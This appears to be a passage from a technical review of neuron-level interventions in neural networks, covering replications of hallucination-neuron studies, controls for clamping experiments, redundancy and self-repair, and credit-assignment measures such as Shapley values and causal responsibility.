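For the interventions, Vankadaru and colleagues derived their targets from the training examples and steered the model on a held-out 20%. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not make the answers more accurate. Targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset after correction for multiple tests.

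This result rules out a large advantage for the selected neurons, but not a small one. At the upper end of the interval, their effect would be about twice that of random neurons. Some of the 16 tests also had little chance of detecting an effect. Llama hallucinated on only 89 of the artificial PubMedQA questions, so the held-out fifth contained only about 18 hallucinations. The experiment is also not a direct replication of H-Neurons, because it steered one layer at a time and measured factual accuracy instead of compliance.

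### A replication with random neurons from the same layers

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original method in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (web search questions). The probe selected between 2 and 9 of the 348,160 neurons. Detection replicated, though unevenly. For Gemma, AUROC was 0.974 on BioASQ, 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

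They then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or by 2, on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds. For comparison, they intervened on the same number of random neurons in each layer. The share of correct answers was:

| Model and dataset | Natural run | Selected neurons × 0 | Selected neurons × 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
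| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a significant causal effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares suppression with the natural run, not with suppression of random neurons. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from suppressing the selected ones, so that drop is weak evidence that the selected neurons are special.

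The direction of the effect is also odd. If these neurons promoted hallucination, suppressing them should have made the answers more accurate, but accuracy fell. It also fell when Cavus and colleagues doubled the activations, which suggests that the interventions disturbed the models generally. The selection rule may explain the result. Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so the latter's sets may include neurons that are more active on correct answers.

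Their strongest results concern whether the probe found a unique set of neurons for hallucination. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When they resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the average Jaccard index between the selected sets was 0.45 to 0.69. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, although TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four.

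This instability is a known property of the L1 penalty. If two neurons always have the same value, the probe's prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, w1 + w2. If that sum has to be 1, the L1 penalty, |w1| + |w2|, is also 1 whether either neuron gets all the weight or they share it, so the choice is arbitrary. An L2 penalty, w1² + w2², is smallest when they share the weight equally. In every dataset, at most a quarter of the neurons selected with L1 were also among the top neurons with L2.

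When two neurons have nearly identical activations, an arbitrary choice between them does not harm a detector. The choice matters for an intervention, because their outgoing weights can be very different, and probing does not show which neuron influences the answer.

### Ranking neurons by zeroing and by information gain

The hallucination studies select neurons by prediction and then intervene on them. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* instead ranks the same neurons both ways. The task is to copy a domain name or IP address out of a short record in the prompt, and a neuron here is one coordinate of an attention head's output. The causal ranking zeroes each neuron and measures the fall in the correct answer's log-probability. The predictive ranking uses information gain, which is how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the kind of prompt:

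IG = H(class) − Σ_b P(b)·H(class | b)

H is the entropy in bits. The classes are network questions and ordinary arithmetic questions, and b runs over eight equal-sized bins of the neuron's values. The calculation involves no intervention.

The two measures can rank two neurons in opposite orders. Suppose that in the toy detector C and D are malware and A and B are harmless, and that we split each neuron's values into two bins at the median. Then y1 has an information gain of 0 bits, because each bin contains one malware sample and one harmless one, while y2 and y3 each have the maximum of 1 bit. But zeroing y1 lowers the mean score the most, and zeroing y3 has no effect.

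In the five language models, the two rankings agreed on the top neuron only once:

| Model | Top neuron in the two rankings | AUROC of the best causal neuron, original data | AUROC of the single-neuron detector, independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same head, different neuron | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
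| Gemma-4-E4B | Same head, different neuron | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Same head, different neuron | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The search covered only the heads that had already passed causal tests, between one and nine per model. Qwen3-8B had only one such head, so the rankings could not have differed on the head.

Some of the disagreement may come from ties and noise. With equal numbers of network and arithmetic questions, every neuron that separates them perfectly has an information gain of exactly 1 bit, and the order among such neurons is arbitrary. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E2B give the correct answer a log-probability of about −0.0001, which is a probability of 99.99%, so zeroing one neuron may hardly change it, and the causal ranking then depends on very small differences. The logit margin between the correct answer and a wrong one would be a better output measure here. A rank correlation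 over all the neurons would also be more informative than a comparison of the top neuron alone, especially as the study ran the search only once per model.

Even so, neither ranking can replace the other. An engineer needs the neurons with the largest effects to change a model's behaviour, but she needs neurons that predict reliably to monitor it, and a large effect doesn't guarantee reliable prediction. The last column comes from a new test with real internet address records and trivia questions. Three of the five single-neuron detectors did worse than guessing on this test, although four of the five had been almost perfect on the original data. Detectors built on whole heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971.

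### Controls for a clamping claim

A claim that particular neurons control an outcome needs a comparison with other neurons, because almost any intervention changes something. If the other neurons are chosen at random, they should match the selected ones in number and layer, as in the study by Cavus and colleagues. Matching their typical activation size also makes sense, since zeroing a neuron that is already near 0 does almost nothing. For future work, Cavus and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison with neurons whose activations correlate highly with those of the selected ones. This would show whether the selected neurons have more influence than others that predict the outcome about equally well.

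The test should compare selected and random neurons directly, on the same inputs, and use more than one random set. If the selected neurons were no different from random ones, they would still have a larger effect than all R random sets with probability 1/(R + 1). *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons behind invented references, repeats its random control five times, so the selected set would come first by chance with probability 1/6, or about 17%. Getting below 5% by this test alone takes at least 20 random sets.

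As with any scan of many neurons, the experimenter should measure the effect on held-out samples that played no part in choosing the neurons, the strength of the intervention or any other setting. Selection and testing can easily mix. In H-Neurons, for example, Gao and colleagues set the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This sensibly avoids neurons that the model needs for other purposes, but it means that good TriviaQA performance after suppression is no longer independent evidence.

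An experimenter who uses several seeds should state what changes from one seed to the next. Rerunning the same intervention with new seeds measures the randomness in generated answers, but it does not test whether the search would find the same neurons again. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five seeds, and the selected sets of neurons had an average Jaccard index of only 0.467. A claim about specific neurons therefore requires repeating the selection as well as the intervention.

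Finally, the experimenter should check that the rest of the model works. An intervention can reduce hallucinations by stopping the model from answering questions, and the malware study's interventions could push every prediction towards one class. Cavus and colleagues name the lack of a general capability test as the most important gap in their work. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* checks whether the output is still valid JSON, the structured format that the task requires. It was valid in 100% of cases with the selected neurons suppressed and in 97% with random neurons suppressed. This rules out a collapse in formatting, but a damaged model can still produce valid JSON with nonsensical content, so a benchmark of unrelated questions is a better check.

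## Redundancy, cancellation and interaction between neurons

Most of the experiments described so far clamp one neuron at a time. This works well as long as the neurons' contributions are additive. If the neurons interact, one that influences the outcome can still have an average effect of exactly zero, even when there are only two on/off neurons.

### Necessary and sufficient neurons

Suppose y1 and y2 are both 1 on the same half of the samples and both 0 on the other half. An "either" detector outputs M = 1 if y1 + y2 is at least 1. A "both" detector outputs M = 1 only if y1 + y2 is 2. The two detectors agree on every natural input, but they respond differently to clamping:

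| Clamp | Mean of M, "either" detector | Mean of M, "both" detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y1 = 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| y1 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| y1 = 0 and y2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "either" detector, clamping y1 or y2 alone to 0 changes nothing, because the other neuron is still on whenever it is needed. A scan that clamps single neurons to 0 would miss both, although clamping them together takes the mean from 0.5 to 0. Taking absolute values doesn't help, since the effect of clamping either one alone is zero on every sample.

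Clamping a neuron to 0 tests whether it is necessary for the output, and clamping it to 1 tests whether it is sufficient. y1 is sufficient but not necessary in the "either" detector, and necessary but not sufficient in the "both" detector. The binary formula, m(1) − m(0), gives 0.5 in each detector, so it identifies neurons that affect the output but doesn't show which kind of detector they belong to.

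Philosophers call the first case overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the breaking doesn't depend on either one. He recommends running both tests and keeping a neuron that passes either. This produces more false positives, because a neuron that never fires on ordinary inputs can pass the sufficiency test when an experimenter forces it on.

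The two tests can disagree a lot in a real network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They measured the logit margin between the right name and the wrong one. Restoring one attention head's normal value in a run on an altered prompt raised the margin by 2.575, more than any other head. Giving the same head its altered value in a normal run lowered the margin by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest drop. Heads that detect the repeated name "John" showed the opposite pattern. Restoring one alone did almost nothing, because their output is useful only when other heads are also working normally.

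Redundancy also depends on the output measure. With the same two neurons, let M = sigmoid(10·y1 + 10·y2 − 5). Clamping y1 to 0 lowers the mean probability by 0.003, and clamping both lowers it by 0.497. If M is the logit instead, the drops are 5 and 10, so each neuron accounts for half of the combined effect. The logit is therefore worth checking before concluding that a neuron is irrelevant. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. In such models, the effects of several causes of one output usually add up, and each is measurable.

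### Effects that cancel

Now let y1 and y2 be independent, each on for half of the samples, and let M = 1 if exactly one of them is on. With y1 clamped to 0, M equals y2 and has mean 0.5. With y1 clamped to 1, M equals 1 − y2, which also has mean 0.5. The average causal effect of y1 is therefore 0, and so is that of y2. Yet switching y1 from 0 to 1 flips the output on every single sample:

| Samples | M with y1 = 0 | M with y1 = 1 | Effect of switching y1 on |
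|---|---|---|---|
| y2 = 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| y2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average absolute effect is 1, which reveals the neuron's influence. Averages within subgroups also reveal it, but only if the analyst picks the right subgroups. Splitting the samples by y1's natural value would give an average effect of 0 in each group, because y2 is on for half of each group.

If y2 is on for a share p of the samples, the effect of y1 is 1 − 2p. It cancels exactly only at p = 0.5, and is +0.2 at p = 0.4 and −0.2 at p = 0.6.

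Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar reversal in epidemiology, where one study associated alcohol with more infections by the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and fewer in older people. They also found a reversal inside GPT-2 small. Earlier research had identified 26 of its 144 attention heads as the circuit for the naming task. Replacing the other 118 heads' values lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already replaced the circuit's values. As a result, replacing the values of all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing those of the 26 alone.

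A neuron's effects along two routes can also cancel each other. Mueller gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a neuron might raise the score directly and lower it by an equal amount through a later neuron. Its total effect is then zero on every sample, so neither absolute values nor subgroups would reveal the two effects.

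One remedy is to use a later internal value as M instead of the final output. Mueller tried this on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a learned feature that helps continue numbered lists. The published circuit included no inputs to this feature. When he used the feature's own activation as M, he found earlier features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers and then features for increasing sequences. But every internal value has its own causes, and tracing them all produces a graph too large to read.

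### Self-repair in language models

Redundancy can also arise when a later part of the network changes its contribution after an earlier part is disabled. In 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally supply the name in the model's answer, and found that "backup" heads became more active. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues measured this effect layer by layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B.

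In one experiment, researchers gave a transformer 1,209 factual prompts and tracked the logit of its most likely next word. A transformer's final logits are a sum of contributions from all its layers, up to a scaling factor, so by fixing that factor the researchers could measure each layer's direct effect from a normal run. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large if the later layers had simply relied on the missing output.

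The researchers then compared each later layer's direct contribution before and after the replacement. In their example prompts, one later attention layer contributed more, and several late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading word's logit, lowered it less. These changes offset part of the drop in the logit. For attention layer 23 of 32, a linear function of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1.0 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.3 in an ablation experiment.

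Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components by accident and favor networks that tolerate it, but they call this a conjecture. They also studied whole layers, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how much compensation to expect for one neuron.

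Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the redundancy among the heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main name-supplying heads lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups were responsible for the recovery, they removed the three main heads again while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

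Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found it in networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, where performance often dropped right after a disabled layer and recovered in later layers. Networks in one family, TabPFN, typically did not recover from losing an early layer.

### A reserve or a brake?

The word "repair" suggests a reserve that switches on in an emergency. The same measurements could come from a brake that was on all along. Take a neuron y with natural value 1 and a later neuron z, and consider two networks with logit L:

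| | Brake: L = y − z, with z = 0.7·y | Reserve: L = y + z, with z = 0.7·(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural L | 0.3 | 1 |
| y clamped to 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| y clamped to 0, z held at its natural value | −0.7 | 0 |
| z clamped to 0, y natural | 1 | 1 |

In both networks, y has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0.3, so compensation is 70%. The networks differ in the last row, where removing z from the intact network raises the logit by 0.7 if z is a brake and leaves it unchanged if z is a reserve.

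Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the brake explanation. They asked four language models whether short factual statements were true, using pairs of one true and one false statement that differed in one attribute. In each model, they found the one or two neurons that most influenced its answer. They then moved these neurons gradually from their natural values to their values on the paired statement, and tracked the contributions of later components.

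The contributions changed linearly, whereas a component that is inactive below a threshold would give a flat line with a bend. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of those compensated for the change and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings with a median error of 9% of the component's range. In each model, the component featured as an example contributed against the correct verdict before any intervention. In Gemma-2-9B, its contribution rose from −2.1 in the natural run to +3.9 when the experimenters pushed the influential neurons well past their opposite values.

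However, a straight line alone doesn't prove that a component is a brake, because z's contribution in the reserve network above also rises in a straight line as y falls. Opposition in the natural run is stronger evidence, but some of the components that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu tested had no measurable effect there. The experiment also covers only one task and measures the output at a single word.

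Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) give independent evidence that layers partly cancel earlier layers' output in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposites. The pattern emerged during training. It was absent in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues first reported backup heads, so it can't account for all self-repair.

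The backup heads in GPT-2 seem to play different roles. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found one that hurt task performance in the intact network (−0.36) and helped after they disabled the main heads (+0.24), which is consistent with it counteracting the main heads. Another went from +0.05 to +0.31, which looks more like a head that takes over when the main heads are disabled. Three heads labeled "backup" had about the same effect with or without the main heads.

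### Clamping neurons together

The direct remedy for redundancy is to clamp neurons jointly. For two neurons, the interaction is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = effect of clamping both − effect of clamping y1 − effect of clamping y2

In the "either" detector, this interaction term is −0.5 − 0 − 0 = −0.5. With more neurons, there is one such term for every subset of two or more neurons, and the total number of subsets doubles with each neuron added.

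At the speed of CARE's scan of the income network, clamping all 9,591 pairs of the network's 139 neurons would take about 2.3 hours. There are roughly 7 × 10^41 subsets of those neurons, too many to test. Testing every subset of the 13 neurons that CARE selected would take about two hours, but CARE might have left a redundant neuron out of the 13.

Gong and colleagues avoid the search by fixing one set of components in advance. They remove that set and measure how much the effect of each remaining component grows:

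growth = size of effect with the set removed − size of effect with the set intact

The method takes only two altered runs per component, plus two shared ones. On GPT-2 small, the growth score separated the eight known backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network. Removing three other heads, which did similar damage, lowered the AUROC to 0.40, so the method depends on starting from the right set. It also worked less well outside this well-studied circuit, where the average rank correlation between growth and directly measured repair was only 0.12 across twelve further tests.

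In the "either" detector, clamping just one neuron to 0 has no effect, so testing neurons one at a time would not show which to remove first. A greedy search, which adds the most damaging neuron at each step, has the same problem. Running the sufficiency test first would help, since it identifies both neurons.

### Sharing out the credit

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines the results for all subsets into one number per neuron. If every neuron starts clamped to 0 and they are released one at a time, a neuron's Shapley value is the change in M when it is released, averaged over all possible orders.

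In the "either" detector, the first neuron released raises the mean from 0 to 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Each neuron is released first in half of the orderings, so each gets an average value of 0.25. The values always add up to the total effect, here 0.5, and a redundant neuron no longer gets a value of zero. Ghorbani and Zou applied this method to neurons in 2020 under the name Neuron Shapley.

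For large networks, one has to sample the orders. A thousand random orders for 139 neurons require up to 139,000 clamped settings per input, compared with 139 for a plain scan. Most of those settings also clamp a large part of the network, so the average includes many off-distribution activations.

The degree of responsibility, which Chockler and Halpern introduced in 2004, is a narrower measure that applies to one outcome on one input. In its simplest version, it depends on the smallest set of neurons that includes y and would alter the outcome if all its members were changed together, but not if only some of them were. If that set has s members, y has responsibility 1/s. If no such set exists, y has responsibility 0. When both neurons in the "either" detector are on, turning the output off requires changing both, so each has responsibility 1/2. With ten such neurons, each would have 1/10.

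The measures give quite different pictures of the three small detectors:

| Detector | Effect of clamping y1 to 0 | Shapley value of y1 | Responsibility of y1 when both neurons are on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 0 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| Both | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Exactly one | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish a redundant neuron from one that works only with a partner. Responsibility does distinguish them, but it has no sign and requires a yes/no outcome such as "flagged".

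The full definition, part of Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causation, also allows the analyst to hold other variables at the values they actually had, so it can identify a cause despite self-repair. Suppose a backup neuron z switches on only when y is off, and either one triggers the detector. Clamping y to 0 turns z on, so the output stays the same. If z is also held at its actual value of 0, the output changes. The neuron y therefore counts as a cause, with responsibility 1/2 because the test involves two neurons.

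Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, used responsibility to find bugs in Java programs, with pieces of code in place of neurons and small edits in place of clamps. Since no one can try every combination of edits, their tool, SoftRex, uses only a sample. It lowers a location's score if an edit there breaks tests that used to pass or changes the code drastically.

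On 827 real bugs, SoftRex ranked the faulty code first in 103 cases, compared with 89 for the best of eight established formulas. Responsibility alone ranked it first in only 50, which means that much of the gain came from the two penalties. This comparison also used single-line edits, so it is a poor test of whether responsibility helps with redundant faults. The penalty for broken tests would be easy to apply to neural networks, where a clamp that corrects one misclassified input may cause errors on many others.

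### Is a neuron the right unit?

All these methods assume that the individual neuron is a sensible thing to clamp. One neuron may serve several features, though, and one feature may spread over many neurons. Suppose a malware detector has to register whether a program contacts a known criminal server (f1) and whether its file is compressed (f2), each coded as 0 or 1. It stores them in two neurons and uses only the first:

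y1 = f1 + f2

y2 = f1 + 1 − f2

M = (y1 + y2 − 1)/2 = f1

| Contacts server | Compressed | y1, y2 | Natural M | M with y1 clamped to 0 | M with y1 + y2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 2, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Clamping y1 makes the output depend on compression, which the detector normally ignores. The last column shows an intervention on a direction instead, which sets the sum y1 + y2 to 1 and leaves the difference y1 − y2 unchanged. This removes only the information about the server, and it produces only pairs of values that occur naturally. Both interventions lower the mean by 0.5, so the average alone wouldn't show which is better.

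In a real network, someone has to find the right direction first. Sparse autoencoders do this without a hypothesis and return a list of learned features. Mueller points out that they take a lot of compute to train and may no longer fit a model after it is trained further or pruned, although others can reuse them once they exist. The features also reproduce the activations only approximately. Patrawala and colleagues add that the next layer may undo a feature found in one layer's output.

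In causal abstraction, the framework of Geiger and colleagues, the researcher first proposes a simple algorithm, for instance one with a variable for "contacts a criminal server", and then searches for a set of directions that behaves like that variable under intervention. This gives the unit a clear meaning from the start. But the method requires a hypothesis, and as Mueller notes, a poor fit doesn't show how the hypothesis is wrong.

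Two researchers with the same network can clamp exactly the same neuron without training anything. Their result therefore does not depend on the quality of a second model. Choosing neurons as the unit is also not arbitrary, because activation functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately.

A single neuron can sometimes have a large effect. In Llama-3-8B, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu set one neuron to the value it takes on the opposite statement, which removed 52.7% of the model's margin between "true" and "false". In the other three models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57% of the margin. The researchers searched among components whose output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so these neurons may be unusually easy to interpret.

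Intervening on features instead of neurons does not remove the problems of redundancy and cancellation, since two features can also be redundant. The better unit depends on the purpose. CARE repairs a network by changing the weights of particular neurons, so it requires the effects of those neurons, whatever mixture of features they carry. A researcher who claims that a detector relies on a particular feature of its inputs should also intervene on that feature's direction, and check that the output no longer varies with that feature and still responds to the others as before.
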